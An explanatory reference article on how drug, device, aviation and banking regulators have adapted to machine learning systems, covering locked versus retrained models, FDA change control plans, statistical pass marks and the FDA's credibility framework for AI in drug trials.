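# How Drug, Device, Aviation and Bank Regulators Have Adapted to Learning Systems, and What This Suggests for Frontier AI

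## What do safety regulators approve, and why is a learning system hard to approve?

Safety regulators are public bodies that decide whether a product may be sold or a business may keep operating in fields where failure can injure people or cost them their savings. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs and medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation share most of the supervision of American banks.

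Safety regulators developed most of their procedures around things that stay the same, such as a pill with a set formula or an aircraft built to a filed design. Machine learning software fits those procedures badly. It learns its behaviour from training data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, so its makers can change it by retraining it, and it can become less accurate when the world no longer resembles the data. The agencies' experience with such software is now relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because governments are assigning parts of its oversight to existing bodies.

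Each agency applies a settled test, its core doctrine, before it allows a product or practice. The doctrine covers what the agency approves, what evidence it requires, who must prove the case, and which later changes need new approval.

### Four doctrines

A company may not sell a new drug in the United States without an approved application. Under section 355 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, it must submit full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective, together with the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The FDA approves a drug for the conditions of use printed on the label, and a company that wants to add another disease must submit further evidence. Proof of effectiveness requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations, which in practice are clinical trials with a proper comparison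 group and safeguards against bias. Under the 1938 drug act as amended, in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the FDA can withdraw approval when new information leaves too little evidence for the effect claimed on the label. A company that wants to change the formula in any important way must file a supplement and wait for approval.

Medical devices reach the American market by three main routes. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains that in a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with no predicate. The maker shows that the controls available for low- and moderate-risk devices are enough to assure safety and effectiveness, and the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* adds that a successful device can then serve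 as a predicate for others. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes the strictest route, which is for the riskiest devices and requires enough valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. All three routes depend on the intended use, the purpose for which the maker markets the device. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker itself judges whether a modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and files again if it could. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised devices that use AI, most of them cleared through 510(k) by comparison with an existing device.

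An aviation authority approves an aircraft's design. The applicant shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the airworthiness requirements, and the authority then issues a type certificate. Every aircraft built afterwards must conform to the certified design, so the evidence for the original design largely covers later aircraft too. Minor design changes go through a light procedure, major ones need the authority's approval, and a sufficiently extensive redesign needs a new certificate. Software counts as part of the design. Under DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software that the FAA accepts, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they account for any code not linked to a requirement. Engineers call this traceability and apply it more strictly when a failure would have worse consequences.

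Bank supervisors license institutions but do not approve individual models, apart from some that banks use to calculate regulatory capital. A bank must operate safely and soundly for as long as it is open, and this general duty covers its models for lending, fraud and market risk. The three banking agencies describe good practice in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Good practice is for a bank to validate a model, generally before first use, and then monitor it. The bank also arranges "effective challenge", a critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes. If the business need is urgent, the bank may use a model before validation is complete, with tighter limits on it. In the other three fields, the burden of proof falls on the company,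 so a drug company, for example, has to persuade the FDA before it sells anything. A banking agency that wants to order an unwilling bank to stop something must itself establish that the practice is unsafe or unsound.

### One classifier, three ways of running it

Suppose a company trains a classifier to flag collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, then tests it on images not used in training. In this invented example, the test images include 100 confirmed cases, and the classifier flags 90. Write the classifier as f(x; θ), where x is an image and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training sets. The score of 90 depends on both θ and the population P of patients and scanners that supplied the test images, so it is out of date if either changes.

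In a locked model, θ never changes in use. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input. A locked model resembles the fixed product that the doctrines expect, but P can still change. When the hospital buys new scanners or begins to admit older patients, the same classifier flags only 80 cases in 100. Drift is a loss of accuracy caused by such a change in the data or the conditions of use. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms uses the narrower phrase "data drift" for the change in the inputs, and the causes it lists include shifts in patient demographics, disease trends and methods of data collection. So a locked model breaks one assumption, that a test result stays valid. Similarly, an antibiotic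 can lose its effect as bacteria grow resistant, even though its formula stays the same.

Now suppose the company collects new images from the hospital every six months, retrains the classifier, and releases the result as a new version. The model is locked between releases, but the assumption of a fixed product fails here too, because version 2 is not what the FDA reviewed. A newer version is also not necessarily better everywhere. It might flag 93 cases in 100 at the hospital that supplied the new images and 85 at one that did not. In its 2019 paper, the FDA expected many such changes, including retraining on new data, to need review before release under its existing approach to software changes. A maker therefore had to choose between submitting again and leaving an ageing version in use, until the FDA began to accept change plans. Under these plans, described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission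 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it authorises listed future changes along with the device.

A continuously learning model adjusts its parameters θ, perhaps after every confirmed case. Each hospital soon has a different classifier, and no version lasts long enough for anyone to test it. If a version detects 90 of 100 collapsed lungs, that narrows its true detection rate only to between about 83 and 94 per cent. A hospital that sees two collapsed lungs a week needs most of a year to gather 100 new cases, and by then a model that updates daily will have gone through some 350 versions. Pooling cases across hospitals would be faster, but it would not help if each hospital's copy had learned something different. A regulator could still examine the procedure by which the model updates itself, including its limits and checks, but it would then be approving a procedure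 rather than a finished product.

People use the word "adaptive" loosely for these arrangements. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* applies it to both continuous learning and scheduled batch retraining, because either can change a system's behaviour after release. The paper adds that the frequency and scope of the changes determine how feasible oversight is. This broad definition is the useful one, provided we remember that the two methods change systems at different rates.

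Traceability is lost earlier than any of this, at the first training run. An engineer can write down the requirement that the classifier flag small collapses as well as large ones, and can test for it, but cannot point to the parameters that carry it out. Locking the model doesn't change that. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper on how trained software might win approval, lists among the main difficulties the completeness of the training data, the absence of "unintended behaviour" and the limits to human comprehension of what a model does. Aviation authorities therefore have difficulty even with a locked model, while device regulators can accept one much as they accept other software but run into difficulty when somebody wants to retrain it. Banking is affected least, because the Federal Reserve and its sister agencies treat deterioration as an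 ordinary event, after which a bank considers adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

Device regulators have mostly responded by requiring algorithms to stay locked. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI after release, marketed devices with machine learning are generally locked once authorised, and *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports the same preference in China and Japan. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's National Medical Products Administration did not allow learning during use and normally treated any change of algorithm as major, which meant a new submission. A change that came only from new training data counted as major if performance differed from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount. Otherwise, the maker handled it internally.

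That rule is clear, but whether a change is significant depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the change. If the maker draws a new test set for each version, a fall from 90 to 85 hits in 100 cases is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, but a fall from 900 to 850 in 1,000 is clearly significant. A maker who tests less thoroughly may therefore have less to submit. An improvement can also trigger a submission, since the rule covers differences in either direction.

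### Statute, rule and guidance

How firmly a doctrine holds depends partly on whether it rests on a statute, a binding rule or guidance. The De Novo route for devices involves all three. Congress provided for it in section 513(f)(2) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a statute that only Congress can amend. The FDA's *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021) is a binding rule that sets out procedures and criteria for the route. To make or change such a rule, which has the force of law, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. The FDA has also issued guidance on the route, for instance on how it weighs benefits against risks. Guidance is an agency's published advice on how it reads its rules, and it does not itself bind anyone.

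Agencies say explicitly that their guidance is not binding. In the notice for its draft on drug trials, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA tells companies that they may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. The draft itself is marked "Not for implementation". The banking agencies go further. A bank will face no supervisory criticism solely for departing from their model guidance, although the Federal Reserve may still act if poor management of models amounts to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. In Europe, EASA publishes non-binding means of compliance and guidance material under binding EU regulations. Its concept paper on machine learning has less standing than these because EASA offers it as preparation for later rules, not as definitive guidance, though EASA may refer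 to it in an individual certification project.

Regulatory guidance can shape what companies do even though it isn't legally binding. A firm that follows FDA guidance can reasonably expect the agency to accept its approach, while a firm that departs from it has to justify its choice while its product waits to go on sale. Guidance is also quick to change. The banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models with a new text, issued with a two-page cover letter. But guidance cannot give an agency powers it lacks. When the FDA put forward ideas for regulating adaptive algorithms in 2019, it acknowledged that it might need additional statutory authority to implement them fully.

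### A test for whether a doctrine has changed

One can judge how far an agency has moved in response to learning systems by asking whether it has changed (a) what it approves, (b) what evidence it demands, (c) who bears the burden of proof, or (d) which changes need fresh approval. This test is this reference's own and does not come from any agency or statute. If the agency has changed none of these, it has absorbed the technology, meaning it has fitted the technology into its existing core doctrine by adding procedures or guidance. "Absorbed" is not meant as a criticism. An old doctrine may survive because it still works, or through path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to make later departures harder.

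The FDA's 2026 draft guidance on drug trials does not concern AI, but it shows why the type of document alone does not determine the answers. Since 1997 the statute has allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, where the agency had generally looked for two trials. In June 2026 the FDA rewrote its advice on how to meet that standard but did not change the standard itself. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the draft makes a single trial the default rather than the exception, and that the FDA may in future have to justify asking for a second. If the agency finalises the draft in that form, the answer to question (b) will be yes, and the answer to (c) perhaps a partial yes, with no change to the statute.

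The X-ray classifier shows how these questions distinguish regulatory responses that can look alike. If the FDA reviews version 2 just as it reviewed version 1, none of the answers has changed. If it lets the company release version 2 without a new submission, the answer to (d) has changed. If it approves the updating procedure and does not review individual versions, the answer to (a) has changed too. The questions fit bank supervision less neatly, because supervisors have no general approval of models to change. A change there would show up mainly in what evidence supervisors expect a bank to hold and who has to produce it.

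## How can a medical device's AI change after the FDA has cleared it?

Once the FDA has cleared a device, its maker must file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The regulation's examples, which the FDA repeats in its advice on AI, are changes in "design, material, chemical composition, energy source, or manufacturing process", and they suit hardware better than software. A major change in the intended use also requires a new 510(k). The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the original application, even if the effect is small.

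Retraining crosses these thresholds easily. When the maker of the invented X-ray classifier retrains it, the screen, file format and stated purpose stay the same, but the parameters that every reading depends on change. Nobody can tell by looking at the parameters whether the classifier has become better or worse at finding collapsed lungs, so the maker has to test it again. Until it does, the change "could" affect effectiveness. Retraining every six months would therefore mean two submissions a year.

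A device maker can have planned changes reviewed in advance by filing a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make and the tests each one must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without filing again. Plans are optional, and a maker that has one may still send in a new submission for a particular change.

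### From a discussion paper to a statute

In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that a maker's plan for changing its algorithm have two parts. "Pre-specifications" would list the types of change the maker planned, and an "algorithm change protocol" would explain how it would keep the device safe and effective as those changes were made. FDA staff still explain plans in much the same terms, as "what" the maker intends the algorithm to become and "how" it will change. Around that time the agency was also piloting Pre-Cert, a scheme that put more weight on vetting software companies than on reviewing each product.

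The FDA let companies include plans for later changes in their submissions for some time before Congress explicitly authorised the practice, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Congress did so in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change consistent with an approved or cleared plan needs neither a supplement nor a new 510(k).

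According to the FDA's summary of the section, Congress requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes, require particular labelling, and require the maker to notify people if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

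Section 515C applies to every kind of device, including those without software, as FDA staff pointed out in a January 2025 webinar. But it covers only the premarket approval and 510(k) routes. For De Novo requests, the FDA relies on its older power to classify new types of device. It expects to write controls for each type, and these may include requirements for the plan.

The FDA set out the details in guidance, published as a draft in April 2023 and in final form on 4 December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found little difference between the two versions on which changes a plan may cover and what it must contain. The most noticeable change was to the title, which now refers to AI in general, not only machine learning. Healthcare Dive highlighted a new section on tracking versions of a plan.

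The FDA replaced the December text in August 2025 but kept its main design. The FDA's summary of the current version describes the same three-part plan and the same three routes to market. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists labelling and quality-system duties, a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new submission, and example scenarios, all of which the December text also had.

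The FDA may revise its AI guidance again. Its *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft covering all kinds of devices, says the agency may make minor updates to the AI guidance for consistency once the draft is final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the device centre's list of priorities, includes finalising the draft. That fiscal year ended in September 2026, and the draft still appears to be the latest version.

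### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA's December 2024 text recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, rather than a general intention to keep improving. The FDA names three types of change that may be suitable. The maker of the X-ray classifier could plan to retrain it on more films of the same sort to raise its accuracy, and to accept images from two more makes of scanner. It could also plan to extend the classifier's authorised use to a particular group, such as patients over 80, after retraining on more of their films, provided the group already falls within the authorised population.

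The modification protocol is the longest part, and covers four things for every change on the list: data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. Data management covers how the maker will collect and label new films, and how it will keep the test films away from the people and processes that train the model. Test data should generally come from different sites from the training data, to expose a version that has improved only at the hospital that supplied its new images. The retraining part specifies which parts of the model may change and what triggers retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift. For performance evaluation, the maker fixes the metrics, statistical tests and pass marks before it has any results. The update procedures cover how the new version reaches hospitals, what the maker tells users, and how it monitors the device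 afterwards.

The FDA suggests a table with one row for each change and a column for each of these four headings, so that a reviewer can see which methods apply to which change. It calls this traceability, a term with a narrower meaning here than in aviation software. A device maker only has to trace a planned change to the test that will be used to evaluate it, which is possible even when nobody knows what an individual parameter does.

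In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits of the changes against their risks, including the risk of bias. It compares the unchanged device with versions that each include one change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what happens if it makes all of them. For example, if the new scanners produce paler images, retraining on those images might make the classifier worse on films from the old scanners. A maker that tested only the new images would miss this.

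One stated goal of the protocol is for the maker to generate all the information it would otherwise have sent to the FDA. The maker keeps the results in its own records instead. If it later files a new submission for another reason, it should summarise the changes it made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

### Changes outside the intended use

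The statute requires changes to stay within the device's intended use, so the FDA cannot waive that limit in guidance. No plan could let the collapsed-lung classifier start to flag tumours. The FDA also says that changes should generally stay within the device's indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients for which the maker offers it. It considers most changes to the indications too hard to assess in advance. It allows exceptions, such as specifying that the device also works with an additional piece of equipment.

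In the webinar, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that uses an injected drug to highlight possible cancers during a procedure. The plan allows the maker to speed up detection as long as sensitivity (the share of real lesions found) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue correctly left unmarked) stay above set levels. The maker retrains the software according to the protocol, makes it 20 per cent faster and shows that its performance is statistically equivalent to the baseline, so it can release that version without a new submission. If it then wants to release a version for a different dose of the drug, it needs a new submission, because the plan does not mention doses and the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

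This arrangement depends on the device having a purpose narrow enough for the maker to state and test against. Devices built on generative AI often lack such a purpose, and in August the FDA announced a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate them (FDA, 2026).

### Who makes the update, and which hospitals get it

A plan must state whether each change will be made manually or automatically. In a manual update, someone at the company, or a user, reviews the new version or takes some other step before it goes live. An automatic update has no such step, and the FDA calls this continuous learning. The agency "will consider" plans for automatic changes, but says they are more complex to assess. It suggests that makers talk to reviewers before filing and set firm limits on how much the software may change.

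The plan must also say whether a change will be the same everywhere. A global update gives every customer the same new version. Local updates may make the classifier differ between hospitals, or even between patients, so the maker has to explain what local conditions would justify this and may have to monitor the versions differently. Local versions also face the shortage of test cases described earlier, which the FDA's advance authorisation does not fix.

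The FDA recommends that makers tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan for changes, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. As the maker introduces each change, it should add a description of the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should leave out changes it has planned but not made, because a doctor might assume that the version in use already includes them. Listing an update that has not happened could make the device "misbranded", which violates device law. The FDA's public summary of its decision should also outline the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, without revealing trade secrets.

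### When an update fails its test

In the protocol, the maker must commit to recording any test failure it cannot resolve and to withholding that change. It may rerun the test only if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. A batch of corrupted image files would presumably qualify. An unlucky sample of difficult films is a harder case, and a maker with money at stake has a reason to find excuses, so a good protocol would define in advance what justifies a retest.

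If a new version truly fails its tests, the old one stays in use. The maker can retrain and try again under the plan, or take the change to the FDA in a new submission. Releasing the failed version anyway would be a deviation from the plan, as would releasing a version that passed only because test films had leaked into the training set. According to the FDA, a deviation would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, and the agency can respond with seizure or an injunction.

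If an update fails the plan's tests, the maker cannot lower the pass mark on its own, because changing the plan generally counts as a significant change to the device and needs its own submission. The FDA will accept a shorter form of 510(k) for some changes to a company's own plan, and it concentrates its review on what is different. If the FDA and the maker cannot agree on an initial plan, the maker can withdraw it, and the FDA may authorise the device without one.

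### Why the plan counts as part of the device

In a 510(k) review, the FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use as its predicate and considers whether any differences in their technology raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. The FDA defines an authorised plan for changing a device as a "technological characteristic" of that device. This lets the agency include the plan, which is a document, in a comparison that Congress designed for finished products.

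Suppose the predicate is a locked classifier, and the new device is identical except that it comes with a plan for future changes. The reviewer treats the plan as a technological difference and asks whether the new device, with every planned change taken into account, is still substantially equivalent to the predicate. By definition, a plan also covers only one product, so a maker cannot move it from one classifier to another. A maker that significantly alters its device outside the plan has to establish the plan again for the altered version.

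In section 515C, Congress also required a competitor that names this classifier as its predicate, the device it compares its own to, to use the version that the FDA cleared, not version 5, which the maker later released under its plan. Otherwise, a version that no reviewer had examined could set the standard for other companies' devices. Version 5 can serve as a predicate only if the maker submits it in a later 510(k) and the FDA clears it.

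### A pass mark with numbers

Suppose the plan for the X-ray classifier allows retraining on new films if the lower 95 per cent confidence bound on sensitivity stays at or above 0.87. The bound allows for luck in the choice of test films. With a measured sensitivity p on n confirmed cases, a common approximation is

lower bound = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The retrained version finds 455 of 500 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 0.91. The square root comes to about 0.0128, so the bound is 0.91 − 0.025, or about 0.885, and the update passes. If the maker had tested it on 100 cases and it had found 91, the measured sensitivity would be the same, but the square root would be about 0.0286 and the bound about 0.854, so the update would fail. At a measured sensitivity of 0.91, the maker needs about 200 cases to pass.

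The plan should also name the formula for the bounds. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small samples, gives bounds of about 0.882 and 0.838 here. The verdicts are the same, but in a closer case the choice of formula could change the verdict, and a maker that chose after seeing the results could pick the one that passed. The maker also needs a second criterion for false alarms, because a classifier that flagged every film would have a sensitivity of 1 but be useless.

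Under this rule, too little evidence counts against the maker, which has to show that performance is good enough. Under the Chinese rule on retrained models, a small test instead helps the maker by making a new submission less likely. Applying the pass mark to the lower bound means that some good updates fail. A new version with a true sensitivity of 0.91 will miss the mark about one time in seven when tested on 500 cases.

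A bad update can also pass by chance. In theory, a version with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.87 has about one chance in 40 of passing. If the maker tries ten such versions, each on fresh films, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 22 per cent. A plan is therefore stronger if it limits the number of candidates the maker may test or tightens the test with each one.

### Small losses that add up

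Many makers would rather set the pass mark relative to the existing version, because a small loss of sensitivity can be worth accepting in exchange for fewer false alarms. Suppose a plan allows each version to be up to 0.02 worse than the one before. If the first version scores 0.91, the second may score 0.89 and the third 0.87. After ten updates the classifier could be at 0.71 without ever failing a test. If the maker instead compares every version with the original, the pass mark stays at 0.89 however many updates there are. A fixed pass mark such as 0.87 also prevents this gradual decline, although it would let the classifier drop from 0.91 to 0.87 in one update.

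The FDA asks for a modified device to be compared with both the original device and the last modified version. The two comparisons catch different problems. Suppose updates have raised a device's sensitivity to collapsed lungs from 0.91 to 0.95, and the next version scores 0.90. If the allowed drop is 0.02, the new version would pass the comparison with the original, but hospitals that installed it would find fewer collapsed lungs than they did with the previous version.

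Drug researchers call the gradual kind of loss "bio-creep". One trial may show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one, and a later trial that a third drug is not much worse than the second. After enough rounds, the latest drug may hardly work. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies whether the same thing would happen to medical software. It considers a stream of proposed modifications and an automatic policy that approves or rejects each one based on test results. It assumes nothing about how the modifications were made, just as a drug regulator can judge a drug's effects without fully understanding its biology.

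In their simulations, bio-creep occurred frequently under the simple policies a maker might think of first. They then built two policies with guarantees. One limits the expected number of bad approvals over time, and the other limits the proportion of bad versions among those approved and among those used as benchmarks. Both control the error across the whole series of updates, whereas an ordinary test controls it for one update at a time. The simulations show that a reasonable-looking plan can let quality decline, but they don't measure how often this has happened with real devices.

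*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that those guarantees hold only if the patients and the equipment stay the same. This is a serious limitation because a change in one or the other is often the reason for retraining. The paper instead proposes a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve new versions.

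Drift can also cause a fixed pass mark to block an improvement. Take the hospital from the previous section, where new scanners and older patients have cut the original classifier's sensitivity to 0.80. The maker retrains it and reaches 0.85 on current films. The new version is clearly better for those patients, but it falls short of the 0.87 pass mark, so the maker cannot release it under the plan and the hospital keeps the worse one until the FDA has reviewed a new submission. A purely relative criterion would let the update through, but it would also let performance sink as conditions get harder, without requiring anyone to check whether the device is still good enough to use. A fixed floor seems the better choice for a device that can do serious harm, since a regulator ought to see the case it blocks. The drawback is a delay, during which the hospital should at least know that its classifier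 has got worse.

### Planned changes outside the United States

Regulators elsewhere have taken up the same idea, with less legal backing. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that tries to align their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The plan it describes has the same three parts as the American one under slightly different names, stays within the device's original intended use, and includes a mechanism to stop changes that miss their acceptance criteria. Under its five principles, a plan should be bounded, risk-based, evidence-based, transparent, and managed over the product's whole life. These principles match those the FDA published with its British and Canadian counterparts in 2023.

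The document is not binding, and Al-Faruque observes that it is narrower than American law in one respect, because it covers only software. IMDRF notes that some countries may not accept plans at all. Others may allow small revisions to a plan without new authorisation, which the FDA generally does not. A company that sells the same classifier in several countries may therefore be able to release an update in one while it waits for permission in another. It must then either support two versions or hold the update back everywhere.

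Britain's medicines and devices regulator helped write the 2023 principles, but they do not change the law on when a maker needs approval. The European Union does have a legal provision, in the AI Act. Under Article 43, if a high-risk system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment. Under the device regulation, if a notified body (a private organisation that assesses products for the EU) has certified a device's technical files, the maker needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. A change that is exempt under the AI Act can therefore still need approval under the device regulation.

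### Has the FDA changed its doctrine?

Of the doctrine's four parts, the clearest change is to (d), the rule on which modifications need fresh approval. Modifications that once required a submission no longer do if they are on an authorised list and pass their tests. Because section 515C is a statute, a later head of the agency could not undo this just by withdrawing the guidance, though the FDA would still decide which plans to accept.

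Formally, what the FDA authorises has not changed. It still authorises a device, and the maker's plan for changing that device is one of the device's characteristics. In practice, the agency authorises a first version and a procedure for making later versions, which it does not review before they go on sale. This is a partial change, well short of approving a system that learns freely, because the maker has to list the changes and set the pass marks in advance, and keep the device's purpose the same.

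For (b), the evidence, the FDA says that its recommendations do not change the standards for clearance or approval. The maker must collect the same kind of evidence for version 4 as it would have for a submission. But when the FDA decides, it has only a description of the test for version 4, because the results do not exist yet. Whether makers carry out those tests as well as they would if a reviewer were going to read the results is an empirical question.

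The maker still bears the burden of proof (c) until authorisation, but the burden shifts slightly afterwards. In an ordinary review, version 4 stays off the market until the maker resolves any doubts about it. Under a plan, the maker resolves its own doubts. If it does this badly, version 4 stays in hospitals until the FDA finds out and can show that the maker departed from the plan.

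## How do drug regulators judge evidence that an AI model produced?

Drug regulators encounter learning systems as sources of evidence about a drug. For example, a company might use a model to choose trial patients or to inspect vials on a filling line. Retraining that model doesn't change the drug, whereas retraining an X-ray classifier changes the product that the FDA cleared. Regulators still approve the drug itself, but they also have to decide how far to trust the model's output.

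By June 2026 the FDA's drug and biologics centres had received more than 1,000 submissions with AI elements, compared with one in 2016, according to a report from a Drug Information Association meeting (Eglovitch 2026, *DIA*). Most of the submissions concerned cancer. Companies use AI in trials to select patients, predict outcomes and establish endpoints, the results that a trial measures. An FDA official told the meeting that the agency cannot publish everything about these submissions because some information is confidential, so outsiders know the FDA's method mainly from its published advice.

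That advice is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance document. It covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and any office work, such as drafting a submission, that does not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study. Its central idea is credibility, which means evidence-based trust in a model's performance for one context of use only. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering one question. The FDA took these ideas from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices.

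### Seven steps for one trial

The FDA's main example is Drug A, a hypothetical drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under inpatient monitoring for 24 hours after a dose, although the results showed that some were at low risk. For the next trial, the drug's developer proposes using a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values. Those it rates low-risk would go home after the dose.

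In step 1 the company states the question, which here is who can safely go home. In step 2 it defines the context of use by explaining what the model's output is for and whether any other information will feed into the decision. For Drug A, the model's output alone will determine who goes home.

Step 3 is to assess the model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer could be. Both are high for Drug A, because the decision rests on the model alone and a participant could have the reaction at home, far from treatment. The FDA's second example is a camera system that checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. The consequence is high here too, because a badly filled vial can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer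 also independently measures a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The company rates the consequence of a wrong decision about Drug A without considering how it uses the model. A second check can therefore reduce the model's influence, but it cannot make a wrong decision less serious.

The FDA's example ends here, so the numbers that follow are invented. In step 4 the company writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility. For a high-risk model, the FDA may ask for everything on its list, including the model's architecture, the source and labelling of its training data, and the method of testing the finished version on independent data. Suppose the company trains the model on two earlier trials and tests it on a third, in which 40 of 1,000 participants had the reaction. The plan requires the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence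 interval for the reaction rate among participants rated low-risk to be no more than 1 per cent.

In step 5 the company runs the test. The model rates 600 participants as low-risk, and 3 of them had the reaction. That is 0.5 per cent, but with so few cases the upper bound is about 1.5 per cent, so the model fails. If the new trial sent 1,200 people home, the best estimate would be 6 reactions outside hospital, but the data would be consistent with as many as about 17.

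The model was right about 99.5 per cent of the people it rated low-risk. But the reaction is uncommon, so about 96 per cent of 600 people chosen at random would not have had it either. Hussein Ezzeldin, an FDA policy adviser, told the June meeting that AI models are good at finding patterns but not rare events, Eglovitch reports. That weakness matters particularly in a model meant to predict dangerous side effects.

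In step 6 the company documents the results and any departures from its plan. The report may go into a submission, or the company may keep it for inspectors, depending on what the FDA and the company have agreed. Step 7 is the judgement on whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If the answer is no, the company has several options:

- It can test more thoroughly. With 10 reactions among 2,000 low-risk ratings, the rate would still be 0.5 per cent, but the upper bound would fall to about 0.9 per cent and the model would pass.
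- It can reduce the model's influence, for example by having a doctor review each case before the participant leaves.
- It can add a safeguard, such as a monitor that participants wear at home.
- It can try another kind of model, or give up this context of use and keep everyone in hospital.

A doctor's review helps only if the doctor catches the model's mistakes. Under the draft, the company should evaluate the person and the model together when both take part in the decision.

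The seven steps do not specify how good a model has to be. The invented company set the 1 per cent limit itself, and the FDA gives no figure, only the principle that criteria should be stricter when model risk is higher. The company and FDA staff must judge what is strict enough, so the draft strongly encourages them to talk early. Companies that commented on the draft asked for practical examples, as the two it includes stop at step 3.

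Retraining is a smaller problem here than with devices. According to the draft, the FDA typically assesses locked data and information that a model produced at a given point in time. The model is no longer needed once the Drug A trial ends. Retraining it halfway through the trial would still be a problem, because the test in step 5 would then cover only the model that sorted the first half of the participants.

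### The guidance is still a draft

The FDA published the draft in January 2025 and seems not to have finalised it. Eglovitch noted in a second report from the same meeting that in June 2026 the agency was still working through more than 1,400 comments. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide last updated in mid-October, still calls the guidance a draft.

Leadership changes at the agency may have slowed the work. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have left. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact for the drug centre, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the FDA's agency-wide work on AI.

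Companies can use the framework in the meantime, and FDA officials publicly recommend it, but it gives them less assurance than a final version would.

### The European position and the joint principles

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has taken a similar position. Its reflection paper on AI starts from the premise that existing legal requirements apply throughout a medicine's life, according to GMP Compliance's *New EMA Reflection Paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, and it calls for a human-centred approach.

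On 14 January 2026 the two agencies jointly released ten principles. Bleifer (2026), in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development*, describes them as a signal of future guidance but not as formal guidance. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) uses the FDA draft's vocabulary. Under these principles, an AI system should have a clear context of use, and its developers should validate it in proportion to its model risk, document where the data came from, test the whole system including the people who use it, and re-evaluate it on a schedule to catch problems such as drift.

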